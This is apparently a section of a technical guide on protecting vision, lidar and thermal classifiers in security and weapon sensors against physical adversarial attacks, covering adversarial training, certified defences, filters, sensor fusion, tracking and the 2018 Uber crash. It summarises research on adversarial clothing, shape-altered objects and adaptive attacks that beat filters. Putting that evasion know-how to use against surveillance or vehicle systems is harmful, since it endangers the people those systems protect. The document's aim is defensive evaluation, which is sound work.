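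4. *Let the cost of an error decide between close candidates.* For a surveillance camera with a guard behind it, a few points of ordinary accuracy may be worth more than resistance to a rare attack. For a weapon with no later check, a model that is slightly less accurate but much harder to fool is usually the better choice. If no candidate is good enough on both counts, the owner should keep the decision with a person.

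The second step would probably be enough for the harbour detector. A small model could combine machinery tones and their spacing, which an intruder cannot change without slowing down or altering the vessel. The model would have to work well on real ship recordings, where the simple frequency rule would fail.

At the depot, the owner mainly needs to know whether something has entered the track. A light beam across the track can detect this without a classifier, whatever an intruder is wearing. Deer would break the beam too, perhaps six times a night, but a guard can dismiss six pictures in a couple of minutes. Relying on the camera alone would seem to require the third step, since people, vehicles and animals vary too much for a threshold on pixels.

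## Training and protecting a neural classifier

A classifier that needs raw images or spectrograms as input is usually a neural network. There are five broad ways to make one harder to mislead.

| Option | What it does | What it protects against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Trains the network on perturbed inputs with their correct labels | Changes like those in training, sometimes others; no proof | Longer training, often slightly lower ordinary accuracy |
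| Randomised smoothing | Takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input | Any change below a calculated size, with proof | Many runs per input, lower ordinary accuracy |
| Masking | Hides parts of the picture in turn and compares the answers | One patch up to a chosen size, with proof for some pictures | Up to hundreds of runs per picture |
| Input filtering | Removes suspicious areas or detail before classification | Mainly adversaries who do not know about the filter | Extra processing |
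| Secrecy and reserve models | Keeps the model from the adversary, or replaces a stolen one | Adversaries without a good substitute model | Lower accuracy in the versions tested |

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training examples as they are. Adversarial training looks for the weights that

- minimise, over θ, the average over all training examples of
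- the maximum of L(x + δ, y; θ) over all permitted changes δ.

The software alternates between the two parts: it keeps the weights fixed while it searches for a change to the input that raises the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed input. Suppose one set of weights has a loss of 0.1 on an untouched picture and 4.0 under the worst permitted change, while another has losses of 0.3 and 0.8. Ordinary training favours the first set, while adversarial training favours the second, even though it does slightly worse on untouched pictures.

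Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training uses whatever change a short search finds. A network that resists those changes may still fail against changes that a better search finds. The designer also has to choose the permitted changes in advance. The usual choice is a faint change to every pixel, which an adversary cannot produce by painting a truck.

In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on changes closer to physical ones. They wanted it to withstand both patches and adversarial textures, which are computed patterns that cover most of an object, such as a whole outfit. When they doubled the width of the training patch, the detector did worse against every attack they tried, perhaps because a strong pattern over a large area destroys too much of the object for the network to learn from. PBCAT therefore combines a strong change to a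 small part of an object with a faint change to the whole picture. For the strong change, it divides a randomly placed square on the object into 64 cells and alters only the half to which the loss is most sensitive.

The table gives the average precision of Faster R-CNN, the design RAND also used, at detecting people. Average precision combines misses and false alarms over all thresholds. The attacker had full knowledge of each detector and its defence. AdvOD is an earlier method that trains only on faint changes to the whole picture. Jedi, SAC and FNC are filters.

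| Defence | Photographs, unaltered | Photographs, patch | Rendered scenes, unaltered | Rendered scenes, repeating texture | Rendered scenes, camouflage-like texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 88.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| SAC | 96.2 | 57.1 | 85.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| FNC | 96.8 | 53.0 | 81.9 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| AdvOD | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
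| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT scored roughly twice as high as AdvOD against the repeating texture, and less than a point below an undefended detector on unaltered photographs. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 for AdvOD. These are good results for that amount of training, but a score of 60.2 does not mean that the detector finds 60% of people. A buyer would still need to know the miss rate at the threshold the sensor will use.

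The scores come from digital tests. Li and colleagues argue that such tests are sufficient because printed patterns usually work less well than digital ones. They also ran the detector on four videos of people in real adversarial clothing and report that it found the people in most frames, but they give no count. There is less evidence for vehicles. The detector's average score was 37.8 when it had to find 80 classes and every object carried a computed patch, compared with 18.4 for an undefended detector.

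Results also varied with the design of the detector. PBCAT scored 16.8 against the repeating texture on a transformer-based detector, and 26.0 against the camouflage-like texture on a third design. Li and colleagues did not train the popular YOLO detectors, because the method starts from a network already hardened on photographs, and none was available for YOLO. A supplier who offers "PBCAT training" on another detector would need to measure its effect on that detector.

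### Why protection against one change may not cover another

The inner maximum includes only the permitted changes, so training does not penalise a large loss outside that set. A network trained on small square patches might learn to ignore small, sharp-edged squares, which would not help against a patterned coat.

Li and colleagues tested this by removing parts of their method. Training on patches alone gave scores of 1.6 and 0.8 against the two textures, hardly better than no defence. It did not even help against the test patches, where the score was 35.4. Adding the faint whole-picture change raised the three scores to 24.9, 19.5 and 72.8, and choosing the sensitive cells raised them again. (The final score against the repeating texture is 63.3 in this comparison and 60.2 in the main one, so a gap of a few points between methods means little.)

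Protection against one kind of attack sometimes carries over to another. AdvOD's faint changes looked nothing like clothing, yet they raised the score against the repeating texture from 0.2 to 30.5. But the same method scored 0.0 against that texture on the transformer-based detector, and on the third design it lowered the score against patches from 53.9 to 29.9. These results could not have been predicted from the Faster R-CNN figures.

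*Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022), a survey whose current version covers work up to 2025, reports Rao and colleagues' finding that training with patches in fixed places does not protect against an attacker who optimises the patch's location. The survey also found that defences against physical attacks mainly address patches, with too little work on defending against projected light or 3D-printed objects to review systematically. It is also unclear whether RAND's retrained radar detector would withstand attacks that differ from those used in its training.

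A builder can train the classifier on the changes that the threat statement allows an adversary to make, but keep one plausible kind of change only for testing. A good score on that kind is some evidence that the protection extends to changes the classifier was not trained on.

### Randomised smoothing

A classifier has certified robustness on a given input if there is a proof that no change within a stated set alters its answer. The g/L rule gives one such proof, but a deep network's slope L is often too large for the result to be useful. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues published in 2019, does not need L. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label.

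Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB the probability for the runner-up. The vote stays the same under any change whose straight-line size is smaller than

- R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, and Φ no longer stands for a network as it did earlier. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) = −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

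If the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance d from the input, a noisy copy stays on the correct side with probability Φ(d/σ). When 90% of copies stay there, d/σ is 1.28, so d is 0.64 for σ = 0.5. If the boundary has any other shape but the percentages are the same, the input must move at least that far before the vote flips.

This is consistent with the finding that noise tests reveal little about security, because the proof covers the vote, not the network on its own, and proving a little robustness takes a lot of noise. On a small photograph of 3,072 numbers, noise with σ = 0.5 has a total length of about 28, but the guarantee covers only changes up to a length of 0.64. The owner also has to estimate pA from a sample. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all agree, the owner can be 99.9% confident only that pA is above 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.23.

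Suppose a truck fills 100 by 50 pixels and its crew repaints it, changing each of the three colour values in every pixel by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The change affects 15,000 numbers, so its size is 0.2 × √15,000 = 24.5, or 38 times the radius of 0.64. To stay within the radius, the new paint could change each value by only about 0.005, little more than one step on a 256-level scale. The classifier may still recognise the repainted truck, but the certificate is no evidence that it will.

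The radius R is more useful for a classifier that takes a raw sound or radio waveform. The squared size of a change to the waveform is proportional to the change's energy, so the owner can convert R into a limit on the interfering energy that reaches the receiver. The conversion fails if the classifier takes a spectrogram in decibels, because a faint sound can greatly change the value of a quiet cell.

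Smoothing also costs accuracy. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, point out that it seriously reduces ordinary accuracy on demanding collections of photographs.

### Certification by masking

An attacker can change the pixels in a patch by any amount, but the patch occupies only one area, so a defender can try to cover it. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) uses this idea to build a provable defence. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied it to 32-by-32-pixel images in which an attacker could fill any 5-by-5 square. They used 36 masks of 9 by 9 pixels, spaced so that at least one completely covers the patch wherever it lies.

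To certify a clean test picture, the tester classifies it under each of the 36 masks and each of the 630 pairs of masks, which takes 666 runs. The tester certifies the picture only if all 666 classifications are correct.

In service, the software starts with the single masks.

1. If all 36 answers agree, it returns that label.
2. If some differ from the majority, it adds every second mask in turn to each of the dissenting cases. It returns a dissenting label that stays the same throughout.
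3. If no dissenting label does, it returns the majority label.

For a certified picture, this procedure always returns the correct label, regardless of the attacker's pattern or skill, provided that there is one patch and it fits under a mask. One of the masks hides the patch, leaving the same image as the clean picture under that mask. The tester has already checked that image with every second mask, so the correct label passes step 2. A wrong label fails step 2 because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label.

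The table gives certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a method classifies correctly and can certify. The first four rows come from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the next two from Saxena and colleagues, and the last two from Zhou and colleagues. PatchCURE is a faster successor to PatchCleanser.

| Method and pictures | Patch size, share of picture | Correct on unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy |
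|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, 1,000 classes | 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| PatchCleanser, 1,000 classes | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCleanser, 1,000 classes | 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| PatchCleanser, ten easy classes | 2% | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| PatchCleanser, traffic signs, ordinary training | 2.4% | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| PatchCleanser, traffic signs, training with masks | 2.4% | 93.7% | 60.0% |
| PatchCURE, 1,000 classes | 2% | 81.4% | 53.4% |
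| MRCert, 1,000 classes | 2% | 81.3% | 39.5% |

The traffic-sign results show that the defence's performance depends heavily on what is being classified. Speed-limit signs differ only in the digits at the centre, and a mask over the digits makes 30, 50 and 80 look alike. Saxena and colleagues raised the certified share from 4.8% to 60.0% by training the network on pictures that the defence's own masks partly covered. With ordinary training, the defence slightly lowered accuracy on pictures with computed patches, from 76.6% to 74.6%. After training with masks, accuracy with the defence was 85.7%, but the attacker had computed those patches for the undefended network, whereas the certified 60.0% holds against an attacker who knows about the masks.

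Lyu and colleagues claim 75.5% for 2% patches with a single round of masks. Their method places the masks so that exactly *k* of them cover any patch. If the classifier's answers under the masks disagree, the method returns a label that appears exactly *k* times. An attacker could apparently satisfy that rule by causing the same wrong label under exactly *k* of the masks that do not cover the patch. The four theorems in the main text cover only mask placement and do not rule out this attack, so 62.1% is the safer figure for planning. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) also gives 62.1%.

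In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a 2% patch is a square of about 32 by 32. The repainted truck covers 100 by 50 pixels, or 10% of the picture. Any mask that hid all of its paint would also hide the truck, so no masking method can certify a picture against a complete repaint or a tarpaulin. Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor a leading smoothing-based method could certify any picture against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels or larger.

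A sensor in the field is not given the correct label or told whether the picture already contains a patch. Zhou and colleagues prove that the earlier masking methods can never certify a picture whose patch has changed the network's answer, even when they recover the correct label. *MRCert* uses up to four masks at once and can certify labels while the sensor is in use. Among photographs that a computed patch had made the network misclassify, it returned a certified correct label for 35.1% of those with patches of 16 by 16 pixels and 24.8% of those with patches of 32 by 32.

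Such a certificate guarantees only that a patch has not changed the system's answer, which may have been wrong even without the patch. The calculation took 34 hours for a standard set of 50,000 photographs on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds each. That delay is acceptable where guards need ten minutes to reach the fence, but it is too long for a weapon seeker.

A warning may be enough when a person can respond to it. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that guarantees a warning for every harmful patch on a certified image but does not guarantee the correct label.

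Most of this work assumes one label per picture, but *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser to pictures with several labels. Many sensors use detectors instead of classifiers, and Li and colleagues observe that certified methods for detectors so far withstand only tiny changes and run slowly.

### Filters and attacks designed to beat them

An input filter is meant to remove a hostile pattern before the picture reaches the network. Wei and colleagues describe several designs. Jedi searches for areas with unusually dense, unpredictable detail, which is typical of computed patches. SAC uses a second network to outline the patch and then blanks it out. Other designs blur fine detail or repaint suspicious areas with an image generator.

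Several of these filters first appeared at leading computer-vision conferences. Li and colleagues then tested ten defences that did not use adversarial training, each against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of that defence. Jedi and SAC still helped against patches, though two of the ten left the detector with a lower score than no defence. None of the ten scored above 6.0 against the textures, which can cover a whole coat and so leave no small suspicious area for a filter to remove.

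To make an adaptive attack, the attacker treats the filter and the network as one model and computes a pattern that gets past both. Some filters contain a step that blocks this calculation, such as a yes-or-no decision about whether to blank out an area. An attack that doesn't work around this step can fail, so the filter, like a decision tree, can look stronger than it is. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed how to replace the blocked step with a smooth approximation while computing the pattern. The attacker then tests the finished pattern on the real filter.

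One of the checks on drone trackers also failed once Xie and colleagues designed their umbrella pattern to evade it. A filter can still be worth having if it is cheap and the likely adversary is a thief with a downloaded pattern, but the owner should not rely on it against an intelligence service that has bought the same product.

### Secrecy and reserve models

Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested two ways of keeping an attacker from obtaining a good copy of the model, using the network for classifying small photographs from their experiment on attackers' knowledge. In the first, they shuffled the pixels of every picture before classification. Attacks became much less effective regardless of how much the attacker knew about the model, but accuracy fell by about 20% because such networks rely on patterns among neighbouring pixels, which shuffling breaks up.

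The tests did not include an attacker who learns of the defence. Someone who extracts the shuffling order from a captured sensor can add the same shuffle to a copy of the model. Shuffling only rearranges the numbers, so it does not block the attacker's calculation. The owner would then lose the protection but still have the 20% penalty. Giving each sensor its own order would limit the damage to one unit, but each sensor would need a separately trained network.

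In the second test, they split the training data among three models, so that the owner could use one and keep two in reserve in case someone stole the first. Under a black-box attack, each of the three scored 10% to 12%, hardly better than guessing, while one model trained on all the data scored 18%. A single model whose weights the attacker had stolen scored 8%. Splitting the data would therefore lower the score by six to eight percentage points before a theft, and switching to a reserve model would raise it by two to four afterwards. Zhang and colleagues recommend the method only when the model is likely to be stolen.

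RAND's other results suggest a better version, in which the reserve model has a different architecture and is trained on all the data. When an attacker had the training data but guessed the wrong architecture, the network was 16% accurate under attack. The reserve model might therefore do about as well after a theft, without weakening the model in service. RAND did not test this arrangement, and 16% is far too low to rely on.

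Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the training data and the model's details secret. This takes little effort and makes it harder for an adversary to build a good substitute model. But an owner cannot tell when a secret has leaked, so the threat statement should also record how the sensor performs once the adversary has the model's weights.

### What a claim of robustness has to include

A supplier's statement that a sensor "withstands 95% of patch attacks" leaves out nearly everything a buyer needs. A usable claim gives

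- the permitted changes in physical units, such as the size of a panel and the distance at which someone wears it;
- the rates of misses and false alarms at the threshold in use, on unaltered and attacked inputs, with and without the defence;
- the result of an adaptive attack by people who had the weights and every detail of the defence, including how they dealt with any step that blocks the calculation;
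- the result for at least one kind of change that was absent from training;
- for a certificate, the share of inputs that receive one, the time each takes, and whether the sensor can issue it in service.

The supplier should also report the classifier's accuracy when the attackers had no limit on how much they could change the image. It should fall to zero, since they could replace the whole picture. If it does not, their attack was faulty, and its failure with smaller changes is no evidence that the defence works.

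For the depot camera, a claim in this form might cover a person carrying a 40 by 40 cm printed panel between 60 and 20 metres from the lens. It would give the number of passes on which the camera missed the person with the printed panel, with a plain panel of the same size, and with no panel. The buyer could then repeat the trial on the track with the supplier's panel before accepting the camera.

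## Combining sensors and observations over time

A hardened classifier still has only one view of the scene. Adding sensors or observing for longer can force an adversary to cause several errors instead of one. How much this helps depends on how the software combines the results and whether a single action by the adversary can corrupt several of them.

### Counting votes

Suppose three sensors watch the same place. Each misses 10% of targets and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when no target is present. Their errors are independent, so an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by another. The software can report a target when at least two sensors detect one (a majority vote) or when at least one does ("any one suffices").

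If three sensors each miss 10% of targets and their errors are independent, a majority vote misses a target when exactly two sensors miss it (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%) or all three do (0.1³ = 0.1%), for a total of 2.8%. If each sensor has a 5% false-alarm rate, the same calculation with 5% in place of 10% gives the majority vote a false-alarm rate of about 0.7%. When a detection by any one sensor is enough, the system misses a target only if all three sensors miss it, which has a probability of 0.1%.

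| What happens | Majority vote | Any one suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, no attack | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Misses, adversary blinds one sensor | 19% | 1% |
| Misses, adversary blinds two sensors | 100% | 10% |
| False alarms, no attack | 0.7% | 14.3% |
| False alarms, adversary makes one sensor report a target | 9.8% | 100% |

With one sensor blinded, the majority vote misses almost twice as many targets as a single working sensor would, because both remaining sensors must detect the target. The "any one suffices" rule is much harder to hide from, but anyone who can trigger the weakest sensor can cause a false alarm at will. The best rule therefore depends on the adversary's goal, which the threat statement should already record. A depot at risk from intruders might use "any one suffices", while an air-defence battery that must conserve interceptors has more reason to wait for a second sensor.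 A weapon seeker could require all three sensors to agree, in which case it would miss 27% of targets and lock on when no target is present about once in 8,000 occasions. Blinding one sensor would then always prevent it from locking on.

An owner can vary the response with the number of reports. If the system sends a guard a picture after one sensor's report but sends a patrol only after two reports, it misses little and seldom sends the patrol unnecessarily.

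Extra sensors can also make a system worse. Suppose a good sensor misses 10% of targets and the owner adds two cheap ones that each miss 40%. A majority vote of the three misses 20.8%, because the cheap sensors can outvote the good one. An adversary who can fool both cheap sensors does not need to fool the good one. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, likewise warn that sensor fusion, which combines evidence from several sensors into one decision, can amplify one network's error.

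Weighting each sensor's output by how strongly it indicates that a target is present or absent works better than voting. With the rates above, a sensor is 18 times as likely to report a target when there is one (90% against 5%), and 9.5 times as likely to report nothing when there is none (95% against 10%). Now suppose there is an even chance that an intruder has blinded the camera. The camera would then miss 55% of intruders, so its silence would be only 1.7 times as likely without an intruder as with one. A report would still be nine times as likely with an intruder as without one. The software should therefore almost ignore the camera's silence but still act on its reports. If a sensor is easy to trigger falsely but hard to blind, the software should almost ignore its reports but still rely on its silence.

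### Whether the errors are independent

The figure of 0.1% depends heavily on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that fog blinds all three sensors 5% of the time, and that they otherwise fail independently, at a rate that keeps each sensor's overall miss rate at 10%. The "any one suffices" rule then misses 5.0% of targets, fifty times as many as before, and the majority vote misses 5.8%. Each sensor's own accuracy is the same in both cases, so measuring the sensors separately would not reveal the difference.

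An owner can check whether sensors fail independently by sending people or vehicles past all of them and counting how often two miss the same pass. If two sensors each miss 10% of passes and their misses are independent, both should miss about 10 passes in 1,000. A trial of 100 passes is too short because it would produce only one shared miss on average.

The result applies only to the conditions of the trial. Two sensors that fail separately in clear weather, when no one is trying to fool them, may fail together in fog or when someone has built an object to fool both.

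### One object against camera and lidar

Zhang and colleagues at RAND wrote in 2022 that adversarial attacks were limited to one type of sensor and "would likely be defeated by multisensor capabilities". They pointed out that a printed patch over a vehicle would not fool an imaging radar or a system that intercepts radio signals. They did not test a combined system against an attack.

The first half of that claim was already out of date. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, had computed the shape of a single object to mislead both a vehicle's camera and its lidar. A sticker changes an object's colour, which hardly affects a lidar, but changing the object's shape alters both the camera image and the laser returns, so the adversary does not have to coordinate two attacks.

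Researchers computed altered shapes for traffic cones, benches and toy cars to hide them from four pairings of camera and lidar networks from two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI. An attack counted as a success only if both networks missed the object, so a rule that accepts a detection from either network would also have failed. In 100 real driving scenes, with the object added by software, the attack succeeded every time with cones and benches and 91% to 97% of the time with toy cars. Random shape changes of a similar size succeeded in only 8% of scenes, so the computation mattered. Objects computed for one pairing fooled the others about 75% of the time.

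The physical tests are thinner.

| Test | Ordinary object | Computed object |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar on a real vehicle, 75 cm cube | Found in 84 of 99 frames | Found in 1 of 108 frames |
| Camera and lidar, miniature road, small printed cone | Found at 19 of 20 positions | Found at 2 of 20 positions |
| Complete driving system, simulated at 30 km/h | 0 collisions in 100 runs | 100 collisions in 100 runs |

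The positions on the miniature road correspond to a cone 3 to 3.5 m away, where a car at ordinary speed could no longer stop in time anyway. The vehicle test used an early lidar network and no camera. In most tests the attackers had full knowledge of the networks, and they did not attack systems that use another neural network to combine the sensors. In the simulation, however, both networks missed the cone in every frame until the car hit it.

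Cao and colleagues tried several existing defences. The best reduced the attack's success rate to 66% when the attacker had not adapted to it. The researchers suggest adding radar, or cameras and lidars at other positions, but note that changing an object's shape may also affect radar.

The cone still appeared in the lidar's measurements, so a rule that stops the car for any solid, metre-tall object in the lane might have prevented the crash, though it would also stop the car for some harmless objects. Such a rule would provide more independent evidence than a second network trained to recognise cones.

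### Clothing against visible and thermal cameras

Systems that watch a site at night commonly pair a visible-light camera with a thermal one. Earlier attacks on such pairs mostly used flat patches, which worked only from a narrow range of angles. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, made whole outfits that alter a person's appearance to both cameras from every side.

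Some detectors merge the two pictures before the network processes them, some merge them inside the network, and some merge the outputs of two networks. The table gives the share of images in which each kind of detector missed the wearer. The last two rows come from a pair of detectors that work separately.

| Detector | Ordinary clothing | Random pattern | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges the pictures | 15.2% | 15.6% | 73.5% |
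| Merges inside the network | 19.6% | 21.5% | 76.5% |
| Merges the answers | 15.3% | 15.3% | 79.2% |
| Visible light only | 9.4% | 8.8% | 61.2% |
| Thermal only | 11.6% | 9.7% | 64.4% |

Five volunteers wore the clothes indoors and outdoors, 2 to 15 m from the cameras, and the researchers scored 5,220 pairs of images from 116 videos. Random patterns made almost no difference. The computed patterns had an average success rate of 71.0%, compared with 99.6% in digital tests, so they lost some of their effect outdoors and on real bodies. The researchers also counted a misplaced detection box as a miss, although it might still have set off an alarm.

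The merged detectors did worse than the separate ones, but they also missed more people in ordinary clothing, so the merging may not be the cause. If the owner raises an alarm when either of the separate detectors finds someone, the wearer escapes only when both miss. The separate miss rates show only that this would happen between 26% and 61% of the time, with the figure higher if the detectors tend to fail on the same images.

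In digital tests, clothing optimised to fool one of the merged detectors fooled the pair of separate detectors at most 1.0% of the time. Clothing optimised against all the detector designs together fooled that pair 96.2% of the time, and fooled four detectors not used in the optimisation 76.4% to 99.0% of the time. An unusual way of combining cameras therefore stops protecting its owner once an attacker optimises against it too. The attack still succeeded at least 70% of the time against each of eight defences, including adversarial training and the Jedi filter.

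*Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2025) describes clothing that the wearer can switch on to evade detection. In its published example, a thermal detector detected the wearer with 0.84 confidence and a visible-light detector with 0.85. Both scores fell below 0.4 after the wearer activated the clothing. One example can't establish a success rate, but someone wearing such a garment could pass an inspection at the gate and activate it on the way to the fence.

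The strength of RAND's argument depends on how different the sensors are. None of these attacks covers the combination of camera, imaging radar and radio interceptor that Zhang and colleagues had in mind. However, an adversary may not need a computed attack against that combination either. A metal roof hides a truck from the camera and the radar, and switching off the truck's radio leaves the interceptor nothing to detect.

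*SoK*, the review of attacks on autonomous vehicles, covers 48 studies and finds that few target the combining of sensors and that real-world tests are limited. Those few include attacks that used objects to interfere with camera, lidar and radar at the same time. The review argues that the software that reconciles the sensors' readings becomes another point of failure, but it demonstrated this only in simulation, using an infrared laser and false lidar returns.

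### A detection every 3.3 seconds

Watching for longer is like adding sensors, because each new frame is another chance to notice the target. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a detector fooled by a patch in 99% of frames would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds of video. With a 1% chance of success per frame, the first success takes 100 frames on average, which is 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second.

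This assumes that errors in different frames are uncorrelated, according to a note in the RAND report. But frames a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a pattern that works in one will usually work in the next. If all 30 frames in any one second succeed or fail together, the detector has only one independent chance per second, and the average wait is about 100 seconds.

At the ammunition depot, an intruder needs four minutes to reach the fence. If the result in each frame were independent, the camera would detect a vehicle carrying such a patch about 72 times in that period. If all frames within a second gave the same result, the chance of no detection would be 9% (0.99²⁴⁰).

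To suppress false alarms, designers often require detections in several consecutive frames before the system raises an alarm. If frames are independent and each has a 1% chance of detection, three detections in a row would occur about once every nine hours. Requiring any three detections within ten seconds would catch the vehicle in about 58% of ten-second periods, but this works only if false alarms occur in far fewer than 1% of frames. The favourable figure of 3.3 seconds therefore assumes both independent frames and software that can act on a single detection.

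The clothing trial raises the same question, because Zhu and colleagues scored separate images taken a second apart. If someone took ten seconds to cross the view of the detector that missed 76.5% of images, it would miss them in all ten images on 7% of crossings if the images were independent, and on 76.5% if every crossing succeeded or failed as a whole. Buyers should therefore ask for the share of complete passes without an alarm and the longest gap between detections.

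### Tracking

A tracker is software that links detections in successive frames into the path of one object. It estimates each object's position and speed, predicts where the object will be in the next frame, and looks for a detection near that point. If a truck moves at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h), the tracker predicts that it will be 14 m further along a second later. A detection 15 m along probably belongs to the same truck, and one 60 m along does not. When no detection fits, the tracker can keep predicting the object's position for a while before dropping it.

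Combining observations over time helps against an attack that works only some of the time, since a few frames in which the attack fails may be enough to keep following the target. Following the target is harder when those frames are far apart. In a gap of 3.3 seconds, the truck moves 46 m, and other vehicles may have come near its predicted position.

Zhang and colleagues recommend something like a multi-hypothesis tracker, which keeps several explanations open. If a detection disappears and another appears 40 m further on, the tracker can keep both "one truck, missed for three seconds" and "two different trucks" until later frames make one more likely.

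A tracker can also carry a mistake into later frames. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, observe that hiding from one frame may matter little if the system recovers the person's identity later, but that attacks on trackers can create false paths or swap identities. Suppose a guard has marked a worker as harmless and an intruder walks close to the worker. If the tracker swaps their identities, the intruder is marked "harmless" from then on, even though the detector has found both people in every frame.

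### The 2018 Uber crash

A fatal accident that involved no attack shows how a system can collect enough evidence and then discard it. On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she crossed the road outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported on its investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

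About six seconds before an Uber self-driving car hit a woman pushing a bicycle, its radar detected her, followed soon by its lidar, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. The software repeatedly changed her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown. Each label affected how the software predicted she would move. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane in the same direction as the car.

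Zhang and colleagues recount from the investigation that the software also deleted the object's tracking history whenever the label changed, which happened at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds. Each time, it had to start again without the pedestrian's earlier positions, which would have shown that she was crossing. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the software recognised a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to brake safely.

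The camera did not detect the woman until two seconds before the impact. Zhang and colleagues count two of the three sensor systems as having failed, and conclude that a majority vote can fail because a case that is hard for one sensor may be hard for another. If a detection by any one sensor had been enough, the system could have acted much earlier, provided its software was designed to brake for objects it could not classify.

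Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. According to Zhang and colleagues, the investigators reported that this version would have prevented the collision.

An adversary could exploit the original design by making an object's label change repeatedly, without hiding the object. A buyer can test for this by changing the labels in recorded data, leaving the positions unchanged, and checking that the predicted path stays the same.

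### Checks against physical limits

Software can also compare a detection with what is physically possible. A truck cannot move 60 m between two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart, since that would require a speed of 1,800 m/s. A person who appears 150 pixels tall at 20 m should appear about 75 pixels tall at 40 m. If the bounding box halves in height while a separate distance sensor still reads 20 m, something is wrong, because the person appears to have shrunk to half their size.

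These checks are strongest when they rely on a quantity that the adversary cannot easily change. Inertial sensors exposed false lidar returns in Nagata and colleagues' tests because a roadside laser cannot alter how the vehicle accelerates. Radar allows a similar check because it can measure an object's speed directly from the echo's frequency shift and also calculate it from the change in distance. The two speeds may differ if a false echo is poorly made, but an emitter that controls both delay and frequency can make them agree.

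Checking whether sensors agree does not catch a deception that is consistent across them. *SoK* describes "frustum attacks", which are harder to detect because they keep the camera and lidar evidence consistent. A camera measures direction much better than distance, so false laser returns on the line of sight to a real car could agree with the picture while making the car appear too near. Similarly, checking only whether the visible and thermal cameras agree would not detect clothing that fools both.

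Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest using disagreement between visible and thermal cameras as a warning. Disagreement is easy to check for, but ordinary errors also cause it. Two independent sensors with the rates used above would disagree on 18% of real targets and 9.5% of the time when nothing is there. If every disagreement raised a full alarm, the system would be back to the "any one suffices" rule. It makes more sense to send the guard a picture only after the disagreement has lasted several seconds.

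### Several scales from one picture

RAND's proposal to analyse each picture at several sizes can be treated as another kind of vote. Zhang and colleagues would use a separate model for each size, combine the answers, and send the picture to a person if the answers are inconsistent.

Models that examine one picture at several scales all start from the same pixels, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Shrinking a picture to half size has much the same effect as doubling the distance. If an adversary has computed a pattern to work from 20 to 40 m, a picture taken at 20 m will probably still fool the detector at half size. At quarter size the pattern may fail, but this helps only if the detector can recognise a person in so few pixels. Each extra scale also adds false alarms. If four scales each raised a false alarm 5% of the time, independently, a system that accepted a detection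 at any one of them would raise a false alarm 18.5% of the time.

### Choosing sensors for the depot

The depot's owner could combine the camera with the light beam and the buried vibration sensor. A blanket the colour of the track may hide an intruder from the camera but not from the beam, and someone who steps over the beam still shakes the ground. Fog could affect both the camera and the beam, so the vibration sensor matters most on foggy nights, which are when an intruder would choose to come.

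Any one of the three sensors could cause a picture to be sent to the guard. Before sending a patrol, the software could require the beam and the vibration sensor to respond in the right order and at a plausible interval. If they are 40 m apart, a person walking at 1 to 2 m/s would take 20 to 40 seconds to get from one to the other. A deer may trigger both sensors in the same way, so the guard will still have to look at the picture.

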